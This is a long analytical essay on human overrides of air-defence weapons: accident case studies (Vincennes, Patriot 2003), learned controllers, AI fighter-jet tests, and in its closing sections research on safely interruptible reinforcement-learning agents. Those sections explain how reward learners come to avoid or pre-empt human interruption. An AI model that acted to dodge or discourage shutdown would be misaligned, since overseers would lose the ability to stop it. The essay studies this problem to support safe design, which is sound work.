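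Cowen and Williams's other main proposal is graceful degradation, in which automation that is running into trouble warns the operator and gives up functions in stages instead of failing suddenly. They give the example of a robot boat with seaweed around its propeller. The automation holds the boat's position by raising the engine power, so an operator who sees only the position will think all is well. Bainbridge was suspicious of graceful degradation because a gradual decline is harder to notice than a clean failure. The two views are compatible if each stage comes with a clear warning, although in a raid that warning would compete with many others. Cowen and Williams present graceful degradation as something to explore and report no trial of it.

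Practice has somewhat better support. Hawley and colleagues cite research from comparable fields in which highly skilled people regained awareness of a situation faster after an interruption. They call for realistic scenarios, feedback after each exercise and enough time to build expertise, partly because inquiries into the Patriot accidents of 2003 had criticised rote drills. An exercise meant to teach overriding would have to include targets that the system gets wrong, because otherwise the crew would only practise agreeing with it. The West Point results are encouraging about training in general, but they don't isolate its effect, and none of the cadets practised stopping a weapon.

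Experimenters have tested related ideas, though not on weapons. Holbrook and colleagues report that making people think analytically before relying on an AI reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. This would take time that an operator under attack may not have. It also doesn't fully prevent overtrust, since Holbrook's own participants committed to an answer first and still gave it up more often than not.

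The other idea is to move tasks back and forth between the person and the computer instead of dividing them permanently. Hawley and colleagues report that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that performance was better with this arrangement than with a fixed division. A ship's crew could track and identify passing aircraft themselves in quiet hours, with the gun unable to fire, and return to automatic mode when a raid seems likely. They would keep more of their skill and know more about the current traffic around them. But they would also change modes more often, so somebody would have to make sure the gun was in the right mode when the first missile appeared.

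## What air-defence accidents show about overrides

Choosing the right mode isn't enough if the people who approve the shot are wrong about the target. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, can fire without a person's approval, but in this case the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire and turned the firing key himself.

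The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the shootdown almost second by second, because the ship's computers had recorded the radar data and many of the operators' button presses. An American admiral was investigating an American ship, and he didn't have the airliner's flight recorder. The investigation's account of the most important points is still fairly easy to trust, because the recordings contradict the crew on those points.

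### Seven minutes over the Gulf

Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian small boats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. In the next few minutes, one of the ship's two main guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply to aim the other that books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre. The airliner flew almost straight at the ship. Crews had standing instructions to label any aircraft from Iran "unknown assumed enemy".

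| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude in the ship's computers | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 feet | Labelled the aircraft "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 feet | Announced that it was an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 | About 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 feet | Held fire, while some operators began to report a descent |
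| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Reported a further descent |
| 06:54:05 | Just under 12 | About 12,400 feet | Turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | (Two missiles hit the airliner) |

The F-14 label came from the ship's identification, friend or foe (IFF) equipment. An operator had set it to pick up replies from the area around Bandar Abbas, and it showed a military code that Iranian F-14s used, but only once and briefly. The setting didn't follow the airliner automatically, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main system recorded only the airliner's own code, but an attacker could also transmit that type of code, so it didn't prove the aircraft was harmless.

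The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the operator who made them most insistently had the correct, rising altitude on his own console. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought the most likely cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress is so sure of what is happening that the mind rejects information that doesn't fit.

The captain was badly placed to catch the mistake. He was following the battle on large screens that couldn't show altitude in real time, and his own screen was set to the small boats. He relied on an officer beside him for the air threat. A readout in front of that officer showed the aircraft climbing, but he passed on the spoken reports without looking at it.

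### Who could have stopped the shot

The missiles could not be fired without Rogers's consent, so he had about as much control as any override could give him. He had known about the aircraft for some four minutes, although Crist put his real decision time at under one minute. He had also held fire once, at the 20-mile range where he had said he would shoot, because the ship had detected no radar emissions from the aircraft.

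Several other people had to act before a missile could be launched. The missile supervisor pressed the button that requests a fire-control radar more than 20 times without success, because the officer coordinating air defence kept pressing the wrong buttons and hadn't completed the authorisation. The officer pressed the right one three seconds after the captain turned the key. Separate steps like these guard against accidental firing but not against a mistake that everyone shares, and here the crew kept trying until the steps worked.

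Headquarters could also have objected. It agreed to the engagement on condition that Vincennes warned the aircraft first, but it had no time to check the identification, so its approval depended on the same F-14 label. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, had its own radar. One of its sailors took the contact for an Iranian pilgrimage flight, and its captain judged that it wasn't a threat. Neither judgement seems to have reached Vincennes. On Vincennes, one officer jumped up and told Captain Rogers that the contact was a "possible COMAIR" (commercial aircraft). Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this, and the engagement went on.

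The airliner's pilots could have turned away if they had understood the radio warnings from Vincennes. The ship's crew addressed the warnings on the military channel to an "Iranian fighter" or an "Iranian F-14", and those on the civil distress channel to an "unidentified aircraft" on a given course and speed. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, blamed the airliner's crew for not monitoring the civil channel. But a pilot who heard the warnings would still have had to work out that they were meant for him.

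The ship's one working Phalanx was the weapon on board most likely to fire by itself. It was in automatic mode at the time, but "hold fire" was switched on, which vetoed any firing.

### Whether a better override would have saved the airliner

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports that the aircraft was descending mattered. Crist thought the last such report "may have been pivotal". Crowe thought it was unlikely to have decided the outcome, because the aircraft would still have been unidentified, silent and flying at the ship. He argued that the crew would have kept treating it as possibly hostile even without the F-14 label.

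Crowe was not impartial. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he had told the public soon after the shootdown that the airliner was diving and was outside its normal air corridor, and the investigation found both claims wrong. He was right that a climb doesn't prove an aircraft harmless. But Rogers had delayed firing at 20 miles because of a single reassuring sign, and a correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have given him a second. Crist's argument is therefore stronger, though nobody can be sure what Rogers would have done.

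A better display might have made a difference, but an extra stop button would not have, since nobody with authority to press it wanted to. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, which was enough time for someone to compare two altitude readings. The system's readings were 11,230 feet at 16 miles and 12,000 feet at 14 miles, which showed that the aircraft was climbing. Crowe recommended looking at ways to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He also wanted a senior officer to confirm any important report that arrived just as the captain was about to fire.

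Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to the seat beside him and left a less experienced one to coordinate the operators. Crist concluded that this removed a double check on the operators' reports, though he didn't think Rogers could have foreseen that effect.

Both reviewers considered the captain's decision reasonable given the information he had. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators had faulted one officer for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. A memorandum in the US Department of Defense file then ordered that an administrative censure be withdrawn.

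### The Tornado and a check that repeated the error

The US Army's Patriot air-defence missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, and both crew members died.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared, indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

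The battery's operating mode isn't entirely clear. The inquiry describes a crew that decided to launch, which suggests semi-automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track, but they don't specify which incidents. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode. In either mode, the battery crew could have stopped the engagement of the Tornado, by withholding approval if it was required or, if it wasn't, by vetoing the launch in the minute they had. The inquiry also lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, meaning only that the battery was working apart from its battalion headquarters.

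The crew's check on Patriot's computer was weaker than it looked. The computer classified a track partly by the lack of an IFF reply, and the crew then checked the result by sending an IFF query, so the same fault in the Tornado would have left both without a reply. The inquiry concluded that the aircraft's IFF wasn't working, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit didn't show.

The battery also lacked the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used, and the inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. The codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in that mode, which it presumably couldn't if its IFF had lost power altogether.

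The crew needed outside information, but its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly, even though the aircraft's IFF was not working.

The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft. But crews had learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". A rule that made them wait for half of the minute they had would have left them somewhat less safe against a real missile, which is a serious risk for people so close to its target.

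Most of the inquiry's suggestions would have stopped the error before it reached the crew. The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The senior officer who reviewed its findings wanted every aircraft to check its IFF with a controller after take-off and to have a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. None of these measures would take time from a crew under attack. Caplin (2004), the minister who reported the findings to Parliament, stressed that no single cause was to blame.

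### The F/A-18 and the order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before any launch. According to Hawley, Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the director meant only to prepare the launchers, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the missile switched on its seeker and searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile, but found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

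Keeping launchers on standby was meant to require a person's consent before firing. But when the system was in automatic mode and a target was already selected, returning a launcher to ready both armed and fired it. The safeguard worked as designed, but the person who released it did not understand that doing so would fire the launcher.

Requiring a separate order to fire would have prevented this launch, since the director hadn't yet decided to engage. It might not have saved the aircraft, because the screen would still have shown a ballistic missile, and a crew with a few seconds to decide could easily have approved the shot. But the false track might also have disappeared while they waited. Of the three main cases, this is the one where a better-designed control was most likely to change the result.

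The crew could also have ordered the missile to abort in flight. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for not doing so. Hawley called this hindsight bias, and he has a good point, because the ability to abort is little use to a crew that believes its missile is heading for the right target. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, since the system had classified the track as a ballistic missile.

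Afterwards the Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. This was a very strong consent requirement, and Hawley says it effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask another service for permission. Patriot units did not fire again in the campaign, and luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

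Hawley, an Army psychologist, had been warning about Patriot's automatic mode since 1992 and had an interest in showing that he was right, but his history of the mode is still useful. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything approaching was a target. Patriot works lower down, among ordinary aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. That changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and the Army was very pleased with the results.

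According to Hawley, the mode was also nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. The launchers' standby setting was one of the few controls available, which may explain why commanders used it for a purpose it was poorly suited to.

### What the Army and the Navy did differently

Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things, and Kahn and colleagues explain that both have semi-automatic and automatic modes. Aegis crews can switch on parts of automatic identification separately, such as sending IFF queries or assigning identities, whereas Patriot handles identification as a single mode.

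Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default, while on a Navy ship several qualified sailors take part in identifying each track, and can do so by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's approach as a bias towards the system and the Navy's as a bias towards the human, and conclude that either can end in disaster. They also report that a 2005 Defense Science Board review blamed the Patriot shootdowns on a chain of human and machine failures, including displays and software that didn't suit the mission.

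The comparison is instructive but can't establish which approach is safer, because it rests on a handful of accidents and because Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave less time for human judgement than most of what a ship encounters. Kahn and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that Aegis identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft. According to the official investigation, Aegis recorded the right altitude and transponder code, but Crowe stressed that nobody had ever claimed it could identify a type of aircraft, which was left to the crew.

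The services were also more alike than the contrast suggests. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns sailors that IFF equipment may be faulty, but tells them to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply doesn't come. Sailors who distrust their equipment may therefore still treat an aircraft as hostile. Patriot's computer also counted a missing reply against an aircraft.

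One reason for this habit is the attack on the frigate USS Stark. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the ship with missiles by mistake and killed 37 of its crew. Stark had failed to fire. The Navy then revised its rules for commanders in the Gulf to make clear that they didn't have to wait for someone to shoot first, and this helped to shape the decision on Vincennes a year later.

*Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper for the Naval War College, opens with a fictional attack on an American destroyer in the South China Sea. The crew has set Aegis to require permission before engaging, which Montgomery describes as standard peacetime practice, and supersonic missiles sink the ship before the crew can react. The scene illustrates the danger of removing automatic fire after every mistaken shot, but because it is fiction, it isn't evidence of how often requiring permission would lead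 to the loss of a ship.

Bode and Watts draw a more pessimistic lesson from their study of four air-defence systems involved in accidents. Two were the systems on Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries, and the other two shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. They argue that automation has gradually turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". They say each new system makes this seem more normal, so governments come to accept weaker human control without ever having agreed to it.

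They set three conditions for meaningful control besides the ability to abort an attack. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The 2003 cases illustrate the first two. The tactical director didn't understand what "ready" would do, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado couldn't see enough of the surrounding air traffic.

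Vincennes fits less well, because its officers had the means to question the label and their consoles showed the correct altitudes, but they believed each other instead. More automation might have helped, such as an alarm when a spoken report didn't match the recorded altitude. Bode and Watts also chose their cases because they were failures, and they published the study with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group. Their cases establish that human control can fail while looking intact, but not how often it does.

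### Three guns and a recent shootdown

In February 1991, Iraq fired a missile at ships off Kuwait, and the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. By the usual account, the Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff, and a few rounds hit Missouri. Nobody was killed. At the gun's rate of fire, those rounds could have left the barrel in a tenth of a second, too fast for anyone to stop them with a veto after the first shot. Holding fire beforehand would have prevented the hits, but the crew had good reason not to do so with a real missile in the air.

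In June 1996 an American A-6 was towing a target for a Japanese destroyer, the Yūgiri, when the ship's Phalanx hit the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected and survived. The usual explanation is that the crew opened fire too early, while the gun could still detect the aircraft. If so, a simple interlock that blocked firing until the aircraft had passed would have helped more than a faster veto.

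Nine South African soldiers died in October 2007 when an anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise. Early reports suggested a computer fault, but later official accounts pointed to a mechanical failure. If the computer was at fault, a stop command that ran through it might have done nothing. A mechanical fault in the gun itself could have defeated even a separate switch. Because the cause is disputed, the accident supports no firm conclusion about which override would have worked.

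Aegis was involved again in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely. The Navy's investigation, released a year later, found that the ship had mistaken returning fighters for anti-ship missiles, and that the captain's decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him. That verdict was harsher than the one Rogers received, although in both cases the weapon needed a person's approval to fire and a person gave it.

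### Where the overrides failed

| What went wrong with the override | Case | Reason for placing it here |
|---|---|---|
| None existed | No certain case, though possibly the South African gun | The cause is in dispute |
| It existed, but nobody could use it in time | USS Missouri | The damaging rounds took a fraction of a second to fire |
| It existed, but nobody used it | Tornado | The crew had about a minute in which to hold fire |
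| It existed, but nobody used it | F/A-18 in 2003, after launch | Nobody ordered the missile to abort, perhaps because nobody knew it was necessary |
| The human decision was the error | F/A-18 in 2003, before launch | The order to get ready released an automatic shot |
| The human decision was the error | Iran Air 655 | The captain approved the shot on false reports |
| The human decision was the error | A-6 | The crew reportedly fired too early |
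| The human decision was the error | F/A-18 in 2024 | The captain approved a shot at a friendly aircraft |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The Tornado shootdown could equally be classed as human error, since the Patriot crew chose to fire, though they followed their rules and training.

In the three main cases, nobody ordered a stop that the equipment then failed to carry out. The accidents therefore provide little evidence about how much an independently wired override helps. They provide more evidence about how much independent information helps, because people on Vincennes and in the Patriot battery had the authority to hold fire but lacked, or didn't look at, information that would have given them a reason to do so.

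The record is also biased because it seldom includes successful vetoes. When a crew stops a shot at a friendly aircraft, nobody dies, so nobody opens an inquiry. The Vincennes investigation mentions a few cases in which crews held fire, but only because a disaster followed. The day before, USS Halsey had warned away an Iranian F-14 without firing. Six minutes before the missiles hit Flight 655, Vincennes challenged an Iranian patrol aircraft, which replied that it would keep its distance. Hawley can cite only anecdotal reports of Patriot's close calls in the 1991 Gulf War.

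Accident reports can't show how often overrides work, because they leave out the mistaken engagements that crews vetoed. Suppose that air-defence systems wrongly select 100 friendly aircraft over some period. If crews veto 95 of those engagements, there are 5 accidents, and if they veto 50, there are 50. In both cases, an investigator who reads only the accident reports will find that the override failed every time. Hawley's figure has the same limitation. He counts two of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003 as friendly fire, which is a worrying share of the shots taken but doesn't account for the wrong targets that crews declined to shoot.

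To estimate how well overrides work, a service would have to log every engagement that a person stopped, including those stopped by mistake because the target was in fact hostile, and later identify each target.

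## How learned controllers change the problem

The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown identified a rule that was too broad, and engineers could narrow it. A trained network that made the same mistake would contain no such rule. Engineers could retrain it on more examples of friendly jets, but they would struggle to work out why it had failed or to show that the retraining had fixed it.

### What engineers can inspect and prove

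The aiming loop, which turns the gun until it points where it should, shows the difference well. In a simple rule-based loop, the motor turns the gun at a speed proportional to the remaining error:

speed = k × error

If k is 5 per second and the gun is 10 degrees off, it starts turning at 50 degrees per second and slows as the error shrinks. After t seconds the remaining error is 10 × e^(−5t) degrees, which is less than a tenth of a degree after one second.

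An engineer can also calculate in advance where this loop will perform poorly. If the target crosses at a steady 10 degrees per second, the gun trails it by 10 ÷ 5 = 2 degrees, so designers add a term to cancel the lag. If the error signal reaches the motor late, the gun overshoots. Once k times the delay exceeds π/2, or about 1.57, each swing is larger than the last. With k at 5, that happens at a delay of about 0.31 seconds. These results assume an idealised mount. A real one has slack in its gears and a top speed, so engineers still have to test it, but they know from the calculations which problems to look for.

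A small network can replace the rule. It takes six readings (the target's two angles, how fast each is changing, and the gun's own two angles), passes them through two layers of 64 units, and produces two motor commands. It has 4,738 adjustable values. Anyone can print them out, but none corresponds to k.

For a network this small, engineers can sometimes prove that its commands stay within certain limits for every input in a given range. This is useful but much weaker than a proof that the gun will settle on the target. A network that reads camera images may have millions of values, and nobody knows how to specify "every possible image of a helicopter" as a range of inputs.

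Testing therefore has to provide much of the assurance that proof provides for the written rule. If a controller passes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Claiming less than one failure in 1,000 requires about 3,000 clean trials, and less than one in a million requires about 3 million. A simulator can run that many, but the resulting bound applies only to the controller's performance in the simulator.

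The choice of test cases matters as much as their number. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, describe the common practice of splitting one dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other. The test cases then closely resemble the training cases, so a high score is weak evidence of how the controller will treat a type of drone first built after the data was collected.

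The written loop responds predictably even to an input that nobody tried. Twice the error produces twice the speed, until the motor reaches its limit. Written rules still fail when their assumptions don't hold. A rule that computes lead for a target on a straight course will miss one that weaves, and a network trained on thousands of weaving targets may well hit it, which is a good reason to want a learned controller. But on an input far from anything in its training, the network's output could be anything from a sensible extension of what it learned to a full-speed swing in the wrong direction. The network produces a command either way, and nothing in the command indicates that the input was unfamiliar.

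### Wrong target, wrong aim

An operator's options for handling a learned controller's mistake depend on whether the mistake is in recognition or in control. In a recognition error, the software aims accurately at the wrong thing. The gun moves smoothly, the track is steady and the display looks normal, so the operator can notice the error only by comparing the software's label with an independent view of the target. A veto is enough to prevent the harm, and taking over the gun would add nothing because the aiming was already accurate.

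Sometimes the recogniser makes the opposite mistake and classifies a real missile as a bird. A veto doesn't help in this case because there is no engagement to stop. The operator has to notice the threat, which the display may not show, and then assign the target by hand or take over the gun.

Control errors are often easier to see. If a gun swings back and forth across its target, anyone watching the barrel can see the problem without knowing what the target is. A small, steady error is less obvious. An aiming error of half a degree puts shots about nine metres off at a range of one kilometre, and the operator may discover this only by watching where they fall. A veto keeps stray rounds from hitting something else, but the ship still needs to be able to fire. Someone must therefore take over through controls that don't depend on the network or, since people are slow, an automatic backup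 must do so.

| Fault | What an operator could notice | Override that helps most |
|---|---|---|
| The software labels a friendly aircraft as hostile | A mismatch between the label and an independent view | Veto |
| The software ignores a real threat | A contact that no weapon is engaging, if the display shows it | Takeover, or a direct order to engage |
| The aim is unstable | A barrel that swings or shakes | Veto, then takeover |
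| The aim is slightly but steadily off | Shots that keep missing on the same side | Takeover |
| A fixed model no longer fits its surroundings | More mistakes over weeks, hard to see in a single watch | Deactivation of the learned function |
| An update has made the model worse | Behaviour that differs from the day before | Deactivation, then a return to the earlier version |

Some designs combine recognition and control in a single network that takes in camera images and puts out motor commands, with no separate step that produces a label. Such a network might perform better than two separate ones, since training can adjust every part of it to the same goal. But the operator then has no label to check and can tell what the gun is about to shoot at only from where it points, which may not show which aircraft is the target when two are close together.

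### Models that change after delivery

A fixed model can become less accurate during its service because the conditions around it change. Colijn and Podar give the example of a change in military uniforms, which can make a system worse at recognising combatants. One wrong label in a watch looks like bad luck, and an operator would need records from many watches to notice that the error rate had doubled. The useful response is to switch off the recogniser until engineers have retrained it. That decision probably belongs to whoever keeps the records, because the person at the console can't see the trend.

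Updating the model can reduce its errors overall but also introduce new ones. For example, a recogniser might get 50 of 10,000 test images wrong before an update and 40 wrong after it. If only 10 of those 40 were among the original 50, the other 30 are images that the old version got right. An operator who has learned where the old version fails will then be checking the wrong cases.

Testing can catch some of this if engineers control the updates, because they can run each version through the same trials before loading it. Testing is much harder if the weapon keeps learning while in use. As Homeland Security News Wire points out, certification establishes that a system met certain requirements at a particular time, and this means less with every change. An enemy can also use camouflage, deception and electronic warfare to distort the data the system learns from. If an update causes a wrongful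 killing, responsibility could lie with the commander, the operator, the developer, the people who trained the model or those who certified it.

Neither of the autonomous drone attacks reported in 2026 involved a weapon that learned on the battlefield, so this danger still lies in the future. Whatever rules treaties eventually set for field learning, the engineering advice seems fairly clear. The crew should be able to switch off learning separately, so that they can keep using the weapon with its behaviour frozen. The weapon should also store the last version of its controller that passed testing, and the display should show which version is running.

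### The nearest evidence: pilots with a switch

There is little public evidence on learned controllers for guns. The closest evidence comes from combat aircraft that trained software flew while a pilot in the cockpit could take back control.

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme in 2019. In August 2020, trained programs fought each other in simulated F-16 fighters, and the winner then beat an experienced pilot in a simulator. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that in December 2022, software from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, over several days in California. The opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot was on board to take over "if anything went awry".

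The programme manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulations. He didn't give details, but such differences matter for any controller that learned mostly in a simulator. The team had planned an intermediate stage with smaller aircraft but skipped it because the X-62A was available.

The X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16 in September 2023, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The team built up from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered 2,000 feet in a little over one second. That would have been too late for a safety pilot to start judging whether something was wrong, so the pilots had to be ready to disengage the software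 well before the closest point.

In the official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, Kohler (2024) reports that safety pilots could independently disengage the software but never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. Kohler adds that aviation had historically prohibited machine learning because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The switch thus helped make the tests acceptable.

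This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because the team made only 21 test flights. Even if no pilot had disengaged the software on any of them, the true disengagement rate could still be about 13% of flights. The safety pilots were also supervising a somewhat different system each time. According to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the software daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight, changing more than 100,000 lines of code over the course of testing. They made these changes on the ground, and the software did not rewrite itself in the air.

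More recent flights have used aircraft closer to those in service. The German defence company Helsing (2025) reported that its Centaur software had flown a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea on 28 May and 3 June 2025. Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. The company says Centaur acquires decades of combat experience in as little as 24 hours. If "decades" means 30 years, that is about 11,000 times faster than real time, so almost everything Centaur has learned comes from a simulator.

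Helsing says that a safety pilot could take back control at all times, but not whether the pilot ever did. The firing arrangement is more relevant to weapons because Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft itself but only told the pilot when to fire, so firing still needed the pilot's consent. Breaking Defense adds that the opponent in the last of the three flights was a real Gripen D. GovCon Exec's *Saab Tests Helsing’s AI Agent in Gripen E Fighter Jet* reports that Saab, which builds the Gripen, said the trials also tested Centaur with changing mission parameters and without essential data. Those are the right kind of tests for unfamiliar inputs, but Saab's statement that it ran them doesn't show how often Centaur failed.

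The U.S. Air Force has since fitted ordinary F-16s with a kit that lets trained software fly them. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) dates the first check flights to June 2026 and the first flights under the software's control to July, with pilots in the cockpit to monitor it. DARPA (2026) says the pilot changes between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch", and that the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged. Flipping the switch back should therefore give the pilot a normal F-16, which is an advantage over a design that builds the learned software into the jet's other systems. DARPA's outgoing programme manager, Brigadier General James Valpiani, still said that many hard questions remained about combat AI's performance and how far people could trust it.

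Saab has also flown its own software on the Gripen E, as Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* reports. The company expects the technology could enter operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*.

These tests are relevant because flying a fighter and aiming a gun both need fast corrections based on sensor readings, and in both a person may have to step in with little warning. A gun is easier to make safe, because a gunner can leave a misbehaving gun stopped until it is needed against another missile, whereas a pilot who disengages the software has to fly the aircraft immediately. But a sailor in the sixth hour of a watch is a less reliable safeguard than a safety pilot, even with an identical switch. The safety pilot is highly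 trained, has only one aircraft to watch, and expects trouble because it is a test.

The safety pilot may also be temporary. Helsing intends to use Centaur on the CA-1 Europa, an uncrewed combat aircraft it is developing with the sensor company Hensoldt, according to *Autonomous combat aircraft to be developed by HENSOLDT and Helsing* (Taylor, 2026). With nobody on board, any human override will depend on a radio link, so the crewed tests will provide little evidence of how well people can step in.

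### When an interruption costs reward

In all of these tests, the developers could assume that the software would not interfere with the switch. Developers need to check this assumption for a controller that learns from reward, because interrupting it usually reduces the reward it collects.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which its owner prefers. But it rains half the time, and whenever it rains on the robot, a person has to shut it down and bring it indoors, and the reward is 0. Ignoring the trip outside, outdoor work averages 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. The person meant only to protect the robot from the rain, but the effect on its training was the same as if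 the owner had halved the reward for outdoor work.

Orseau and Armstrong call a learning system safely interruptible if, however often people interrupt it, it eventually learns to behave as it should if nobody were to interrupt it again. A safely interruptible warehouse robot would keep carrying boxes, without avoiding or seeking out the places where people stop it. Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's own behaviour, imposed from outside, rather than as part of its environment.

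Whether this works depends on how the system learns. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. After every step they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new one. In the formulas, γ is a number below 1 that gives later rewards less weight:

Q-learning: reward + γ × (value of the best next action)

Sarsa: reward + γ × (value of the next action actually taken)

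Sarsa is named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Without interruptions, and with gradually less experimentation, Q-learning and Sarsa both learn the best behaviour, but interruptions can make their results differ. When the robot steps outside, its best next action is to carry a box, worth 1, but in the rain it shuts down instead, worth 0. With γ treated as 1 for simplicity, Q-learning always uses the 1, so its estimate for going outside stays above the 0.6 the robot would get indoors. Sarsa uses 1 half the time and 0 the other half, so its estimate settles at about 0.5 and the robot stays indoors.

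Sarsa needs a small change to fix this. When someone interrupts the robot, the update should use an action the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the person forced. Orseau and Armstrong prove that this version, Safe Sarsa, is safely interruptible, as is Q-learning. The proofs need idealised conditions, including a finite number of situations that the system visits repeatedly and interruptions that leave it some chance to explore. They also cover only the eventual result of learning, and a gun that has fired in a few hundred exercises is far from that point, so what it has learned may still be biased.

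*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that a method's safety under interruption depends on which next action goes into its update, not on whether the method is on-policy or off-policy. Researchers call Sarsa "on-policy" because it learns the value of the behaviour it is following, and Q-learning "off-policy" because it can learn about a different behaviour. One version of Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores interruptions when it learns, as a safe method should.

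They also look at methods that don't use a table but try variations of the whole controller and keep whichever collects the most reward. These methods give the controller an incentive to reach situations where people interrupt it less, and to adjust its immediate behaviour to make interruption less likely. Orseau and Armstrong had already said it was unclear whether all methods of this general kind could easily be made safe. Results about Q-learning therefore don't carry over to a weapon just because it too uses reinforcement learning. A buyer would have to ask which method the developer used and how interrupted runs counted in training.

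Langlois and Everitt point out that a training method that ignores every change to a controller's actions will also ignore damage. If a worn motor turns a gun at half the commanded speed, a controller trained this way will go on planning as if the motor were healthy. Designers want the controller to adapt its plans to the worn motor but not to human interruptions, and the simplest methods don't distinguish between them.

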